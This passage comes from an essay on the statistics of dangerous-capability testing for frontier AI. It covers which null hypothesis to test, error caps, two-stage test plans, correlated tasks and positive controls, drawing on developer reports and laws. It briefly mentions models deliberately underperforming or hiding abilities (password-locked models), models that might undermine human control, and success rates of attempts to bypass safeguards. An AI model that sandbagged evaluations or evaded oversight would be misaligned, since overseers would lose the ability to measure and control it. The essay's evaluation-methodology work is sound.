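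Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. It claims, among other things, that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. "Unlikely" could mean 20% or 2%, and both are above the limit of about 1% for someone with a loss ratio of 100.

Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, that the model was below the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, and kept its existing safeguards. It made the same judgement about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to write scientific reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out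 of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new.

One of these measures suggests growing danger, and the other a remaining weakness. The quoted results come with no cut-off, which Mowshowitz complains about. He also doubts that the method will predict a sudden jump in ability.

He disagrees with Anthropic about a separate threshold for autonomous AI. The independent evaluator METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. An evaluator who started from the null hypothesis that the model is above the threshold would compare the higher figure with the threshold, because they would be asking whether the evidence rules out a speed-up that large.

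OpenAI's handling of Astra is a clearer case of caution by default. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also planned tests with government agencies and selected safety organisations. On September 1 it concluded that Astra met the threshold, and two days later released the model with stronger protections, as described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

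The evidence that settled the matter was mostly not statistical. Neither the August 7 nor the September 1 announcement gives an error rate or a correction for multiple tests. Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that it might have seen the material in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack.

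A single success of this kind shows that a model can do something, without a significance test. But OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems, so somebody had to decide how many were enough. Showing that a capability is absent would have been much harder with a test of that size. With 20 tasks and a threshold of 50%, an evaluator working at the 5% level could clear a model only if it solved five or fewer tasks, and a model with a true success rate of 25% would pass only 62% of the time.

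For each of its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, Google DeepMind sets an earlier "alert threshold" so that it will notice when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The gap between the two thresholds allows for progress between assessments, but it doesn't automatically allow for chance variation in the scores, which needs its own margin.

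When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response, which usually includes safeguards. If the company decides that the model is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, it may change the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the old tests were too easy, but the company should publish its reasons, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it corrected a mistake or avoided a flag.

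Google DeepMind considers the risk from a model acceptable if its assessment "indicates" that the model has reached neither a critical level nor a lower "tracked" level. The framework's rules for testing and accepting risk include no significance level, required power or correction for multiple tests, and the company acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. So it is unclear whether an inconclusive result would count for or against accepting the risk.

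The exception is a tracked level for models that might evade human control. A model reaches this level when, given its abilities and without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine that control. This resembles an above-threshold null for the harm, but someone still has to decide whether the model's abilities are great enough to raise the question.

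Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation, outside testing and deliberate underperformance, which cover some of the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify. It reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although parts of that work are becoming automated. Google DeepMind makes the final judgement itself. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of the latest changes to the framework but criticises its limited external accountability.

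### Laws and codes

Lawmakers have mostly asked developers to explain their thresholds, without prescribing error rates. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to reversing the burden of proof. Companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they determine that the most serious risks are acceptable. They must include a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that testers failed to draw out a model's full abilities. Each company chooses the size of its margin and must justify it.

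California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety frameworks. Neither law specifies a null hypothesis, a significance level or a correction for multiple tests. A developer could apparently satisfy SB 53's publication rules with a plan to release models when test results are inconclusive, as long as it described the plan honestly.

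### Tests that can clear a model but not flag it

Many capability tests give stronger evidence when a model does badly than when it does well. If a model can't work out why a laboratory procedure failed, it probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon. But a model that can work this out may still be a poor guide, because novices may not know what to ask or may lack the manual skills to follow its advice.

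Suppose 99% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones can do such a task, and a model starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it fails, the chance drops to 0.2%. If it succeeds, the chance rises only to 18%. That is easily enough for someone with a loss ratio of 100 to flag the model, but it won't persuade anyone who wants strong proof of danger before accepting expensive safeguards. As models improve, nearly all of them solve the easy tests, so developers move on to harder ones, where the same argument can recur.

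Critics of this cycle want developers to start with a test so demanding that everyone would accept a positive result. One suggestion is a randomised trial in which novices try to make a harmless virus in a real laboratory, some with AI help and some with only the internet. The trial by Hong and colleagues came close to this but could not exclude a doubling of the completion rate. People would also have to agree beforehand on who counts as a novice, which virus to use and how high a success rate would be alarming (5%, say, or 50%). If both groups did well, the result would be worrying, but safeguards on the model would help little.

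A model that fails a very hard test may still be dangerous, so hard tests can't replace the easy ones. To reject the above-threshold null, an evaluator needs tasks that any dangerous model could do. Tasks that safe models can't do are needed when the evaluator has to demonstrate danger. A test plan that allows both verdicts may therefore need two sets of tasks.

### Whether a reversed null would block every model

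A reversed test rarely clears a model just below the threshold unless the test has a very large number of tasks. If developers can't run tests that large, evaluators may eventually be unable to clear any leading model.

This would not necessarily stop releases, since OpenAI released Astra after flagging it. But OpenAI warned that the extra checks could slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

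Developers can also reduce the burden of cautious safeguards after release. Anthropic set the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 conservatively, and they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

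If evaluators can no longer show that the leading models lack dangerous capabilities, the decision to release depends on whether the safeguards work, and testing those also requires choosing a null. Astra refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tested attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. But attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including monitoring and account restrictions. To show that the whole system is good enough, the company would need to set a limit on its failure rate and test the null that the true rate is at or above that limit.

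## Writing and checking a test plan: a worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a model without extra safeguards if tests show it is below the threshold in all ten areas of the running example. The evaluator should write the test plan before anyone sees a score, because choices made afterwards can easily favour one verdict. Researchers call this preregistration. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, treats it as best practice. Under the guide's approach, evaluators document, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the results report before they start setting up the model for testing.

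Publishing the plan for a biology test could reveal dangerous details. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI institutes hold such plans in access-controlled repositories and review the methods before data collection begins. An institute could then confirm a plan's date without publishing the plan. That would partly satisfy *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format with a question about whether a verifiable, timestamped plan existed before developers finished building the evaluation.

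### The decision and the family of tests

The plan starts with the decision, because that determines which tests form the family. Here the developer will release the model only if the evaluator clears it in all ten areas, so the family consists of the tests in those areas. Because the model must pass in every area, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of areas.

The plan must also specify which version of the model to test. METR (2024) recommends the highest-performing version, or a selection the evaluator can justify. In this plan, the evaluator tests one checkpoint without refusal training, using whichever prompting method works best on practice tasks.

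Those practice tasks must not reappear in the final test. NAAIMES calls reusing them one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning the prompts and 20–30% for the final test, although the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. In this plan, each area may need 500 tasks for the final test, so the practice tasks have to be in addition to those 500.

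This step has gone wrong if two people read the plan and count different numbers of tests, or if an area disappears from the list after a pilot run.

### The capped error, the threshold and the margin

The evaluator wants to cap the chance of missing a dangerous capability, so the null hypothesis in each area is that the model is at or above the threshold. The evaluator can check that a plan does this by considering what would happen if every test were cut to ten tasks. If that would make a dangerous model more likely to be released, the plan caps the wrong error.

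The threshold is a success rate of 50%, and the evaluator wants to clear models at 40%, which gives a margin of 10 points. The plan also has to define success, including how many attempts the model gets at each task. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each task in one attempt, and attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of solving it within two, so it is below the threshold with one attempt and above it with two. The number of attempts should reflect how many an attacker could make.

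*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Under this standard, developers should state which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before or after the test. In an invented example, novices score 60%. A model that scores lower probably lacks the capability, and one that scores higher is tested further.

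Changing the threshold after seeing the results is an obvious bad sign. Running an older model that everyone considers safe is also a useful check. If that model scores 48%, the evaluator will rarely clear any newer model and should review the tasks or the threshold before the real test.

### Error rates and sample sizes

The evaluator caps the chance of clearing a dangerous model at 5% and aims for a 90% chance of clearing a model that is at 40% on every test. These rates should be based on the harm from clearing a dangerous model and from failing to clear a safe one, not on convention alone.

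To reach 90%, a single test needs 382 tasks per area, as calculated earlier. That is 3,820 in total, even for a model so weak that 1,000 would have been plenty.

Testing in two stages avoids much of this cost. Each area gets 100 tasks, and any area that the evaluator can't clear gets 400 fresh ones. If both stages used the 5% level, a model at the threshold would have two chances to pass, and would do so with probability

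5% + 95% × 5% = 9.75%

The evaluator therefore tests each stage at 2.5%, which gives

2.5% + 97.5% × 2.5% = 4.9%

A normally distributed score falls more than 1.96 standard errors below its mean 2.5% of the time. The standard error at the threshold is 5 points with 100 tasks and 2.5 points with 400, so the cut-offs are

- first stage: 50 − 1.96 × 5 = 40.2%
- second stage: 50 − 1.96 × 2.5 = 45.1%

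A model with a true success rate of 40% scores below 40.2% in the first stage 51.6% of the time. In the other 48.4% of cases, it goes on to the second stage, where it scores below 45.1% about 98.1% of the time. Its chance of passing in one area is 51.6% + 48.4% × 98.1%, or 99.1%, and its chance of passing in all ten independent areas is 0.991¹⁰, or about 91%. The expected number of tasks is 1,000 + 10 × 0.484 × 400, or about 2,900.

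| True success rate in every area | Chance of clearing all ten: one stage of 100 tasks at 5% | Chance of clearing all ten: two stages at 2.5% each | Average number of tasks in the two-stage plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | over 99% | 1,050 |
| 35% | 45% | over 99% | 1,550 |
| 40% | 1% | 91% | 2,900 |
| 45% | under 0.1% | under 1% | 4,300 |

The two-stage plan saves the most tasks for models well below the threshold. For a model at 45%, it uses more tasks on average than the single large test, and the evaluator has to budget for the maximum of 5,000.

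The evaluator could instead split the 5% into 4% for the first stage and 1% for the second. The average number of tasks for a model at 40% would fall to about 2,600, but the chance of clearing all ten areas would fall to 84%. The evaluator could also judge the second stage on all 500 results instead of the 400 new ones, still at 2.5%. A model at the threshold would pass at most 5% of the time, and the chance of clearing the safe model would rise to about 95%. Using only new tasks is simpler and protects the second stage if the first 100 tasks leak.

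Scores are whole numbers of tasks, so the final plan should use exact binomial probabilities. Clearing an area at 40 or fewer successes out of 100, or 180 or fewer out of 400, would let a model at the threshold pass 5.3% of the time, slightly over the cap. Lowering the second limit to 179 reduces this to 4.8% and leaves about a 90% chance of clearing the safe model in every area.

### The order of testing and the rule for retests

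The plan fixes the order and the number of attempts. All ten areas complete the first stage, the remaining areas go on to the second, and there is no third stage. This has to be in writing to guard against retesting until something passes. BioPharm International describes how some drug manufacturers tested a batch repeatedly until one sample met the specification, then accepted the whole batch on that single pass, a practice the industry calls "testing into compliance". In a capability test, the equivalent warning sign is a retest rule that first appears after a failure.

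At least one AI company has a plan with two stages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's commitment to run in-depth evaluations if preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". An inconclusive first result leads to more testing instead of a release. But the company mentions using prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to draw out the model's abilities only in its description of the in-depth tests. If the preliminary tests use weaker methods, the company could clear a dangerous model without running the in-depth ones.

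Some evaluators can't fix the stages in advance, for example because they choose each task based on the model's last answer. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a test for this situation based on an *e-process*, a running measure of the evidence against the null. If the null is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 no matter when the evaluator stops. The evaluator rejects the null if the e-process reaches 1/alpha, which is 20 for an alpha of 5%. The chance of wrongly rejecting the null is then at most 5%, however the evaluator chose the tasks and the stopping point.

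### What an undetermined result triggers

After the second stage, a score between 45.1% and 54.9% doesn't show at the 2.5% level whether the model is above or below the threshold. In this plan, the developer treats any area where the model scores above 45.1% as dangerous and adds the stronger safeguards. The model stays under temporary safeguards while the second stage runs.

This will be a false alarm for some models. A model at 45% in cybersecurity and very weak elsewhere will fail about 40% of the time. The developer should know this figure before agreeing to the plan, because it will be most tempted to reinterpret the rule when a model fails narrowly.

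*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists the temptation to dismiss early warnings as false positives among the barriers to effective testing. People then spend their remaining effort on justifying the dismissal, often against a tight deadline. A plan is unfinished, and vulnerable to this, if the developer and the evaluator give different answers when asked separately what will happen if the model scores 47% in cybersecurity and below 30% everywhere else.

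### Related tasks

The calculations so far treat every task as independent, so they ignore the design effect. The earlier example, with groups of 25 similar tasks and a correlation of 0.1, had a design effect of 3.4. Kaur gives a design effect of 1.9 for groups of ten with the same correlation.

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so the cut-offs of 40.2% and 45.1% are then too loose. The table shows the effect of using them anyway.

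| Design effect | What 100 and 400 tasks are worth | Chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent tasks) | 100 and 400 | 4.9% |
| 1.9 | 53 and 211 | 15% |
| 3.4 | 29 and 118 | 27% |

With a design effect of 1.9, the correct cut-offs are 36.5% and 43.2%. They restore the 4.9% miss rate but lower the chance of clearing a model at 40% in all ten areas from 91% to about 29%. To get back to 91%, the evaluator would need 1.9 times as many tasks of the same kind, or the same number with less overlap.

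Real benchmarks can be far worse. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation between questions on the same rule is about 0.9. The design effect is about 40, so the benchmark gives only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Allowing for this widens the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points, and three leading models that seemed clearly ranked become statistically indistinguishable. The correlation ranged only from 0.87 to 0.91 across the 30 models tested, so an evaluator may be able to estimate it from older models before fixing the sample size.

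After the test, the evaluator can calculate the standard error from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same group. The term is positive if the model did better than average on both tasks or worse on both. If the answers within a group always agree, the formula in effect counts each group as one observation.

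The evaluator should also keep each group of tasks within one stage. If variations on one theme appear in both stages, the second-stage tasks are not really fresh.

Asking the same question several times creates another kind of group. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted only the prompts that drew a harmful answer. These were about 1.2% of the prompts, but readers can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

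### Positive controls

Testing in two stages does not correct for weak elicitation. If poor prompts lower a model's success rate in cybersecurity from 60% to 40%, the plan will clear the model in that area 99% of the time. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Elicitation also has no natural stopping point because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges, some further improvement will always be possible.

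The evaluator can at least show that the procedure works on a positive control. Drug companies do this when they test whether a new drug disturbs the heart's rhythm. They give some participants moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram. According to Applied Clinical Trials, they do so to show that the trial can detect a change of the size that concerns regulators, typically about 5 milliseconds.

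A capability test also needs a control whose success rate is close to the 50% threshold. A reference model that solves 95% of the tasks with good prompts would still score well above 50% if poor prompts lowered its score by 30 points, so the evaluator would miss the problem. A reference model that solves 60% is more informative. The evaluator could run it on the 400 second-stage tasks in each area and require a score above 54.1%, which is significantly above the threshold at the 5% level. The model would pass in a given area 99% of the time with good prompts, but only 5% of the time if poor prompts lowered its success rate to 50%.

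If the control fails, the result in that area is invalid, and the evaluator needs better prompts and fresh tasks. The control also requires the evaluator to write all the second-stage tasks, even if the tested model never reaches them, so the two-stage plan reduces the work of running and grading tasks but not of writing them.

Finding a suitable control can be difficult, especially for abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) creates such controls by using models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can then check whether fine-tuning (further training) brings out the ability without the password. This is a useful test of the evaluator's methods, but abilities might be harder to bring out in a model that hides them for its own reasons.

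For expert attacks, the evaluator also needs a safe reference model, because a high success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a failed attack reassuring. Kaur considers a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 85% of the time against safe ones. Five independent failures would shift the odds toward safety by a factor of only 7.6, less than the single failure did in the earlier example, where the experts rarely succeeded against safe models.

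### Tests that weaken past the threshold

Even with good prompts, a test may be poor at distinguishing models near the threshold. Bova and colleagues simulate this with a scale of danger from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. Their tests have a detection rate *r* at each level. When the most capable model has reached level *y*, the chance that evaluators have missed the crossing is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from the threshold to *y*

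In one scenario the detection rate is the same at every level, and the chance that the crossing is still undetected at level 10 is just under 10%. This fits a rate of 0.5, because exp(−0.5 × 5) is about 8%. Bova and colleagues then let the rate drop to 0.1 from level 6 upward, as might happen if nobody had the resources to write harder tests. The exponent shrinks to 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. If the threshold lies beyond the drop, the chance is over 80%.

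These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of real tests, and the calculation assumes no false alarms. But the same weakness would harm the two-stage plan. Suppose a model becomes dangerous by gaining a skill that few of the tasks require, so its success rate rises only from 40% to 43%. The evaluator would clear it in that area 86% of the time. As with the impossible tasks described earlier, adding more tasks of the same kind would only make a wrong clearance more likely.

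The evaluator can look for this problem by running the test on a series of older models of increasing ability. If their scores level off just below the threshold while other evidence shows the models improving, the test needs harder or different tasks.

Some dangers may not appear in the tasks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes testing until an upper bound on the chance of a kind of failure not yet seen falls below a set limit. The bound is valid no matter when the evaluator stops. However, the basic version assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who uses the model in ways that the distribution doesn't include.

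### Questions to ask about someone else's report

The first thing to check is how many tests the evaluator ran. The count should include every area, prompting method, checkpoint and safeguard setting, not just those in the results table, and can be compared with the original plan if one exists. If the evaluator used a below-threshold null and corrected for multiple tests, running many tests may have made danger harder to flag. With the reversed null, the greater worry is that the evaluator left out an area, or reported a pass under one weak prompting method chosen from several.

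A reviewer can then check which tests the evaluator corrected, and why. A correction that makes release harder may be unnecessary, but it does not hide danger. If a correction makes release easier, the reviewer needs to see the uncorrected p-values and a reason for the extra protection against false alarms. That reason should refer to the decision the developer had to make, not just to the number of tests run.

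The report should also let readers work out how large a capability the test could have missed. For success rates near 50%, a rough 95% upper bound is the score plus 82/√*n* percentage points, where *n* is the number of independent tasks. A score of 45% on 100 tasks is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 53%. With a design effect of 3.4, the bound rises to about 60%. If the report describes a positive control, readers should check how far above the threshold that model was.

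Many reports lack the numbers for this calculation. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on one another. The 28 reporting criteria from McCaslin and colleagues include the number of items, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. They stress that their standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a flawed test can still meet it.

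The final check is whether the developer could retest after a failure. If so, the report should give the number of attempts, the changes made between them and the significance level for each. A report that covers only the final version of a model may leave out several earlier versions that failed.
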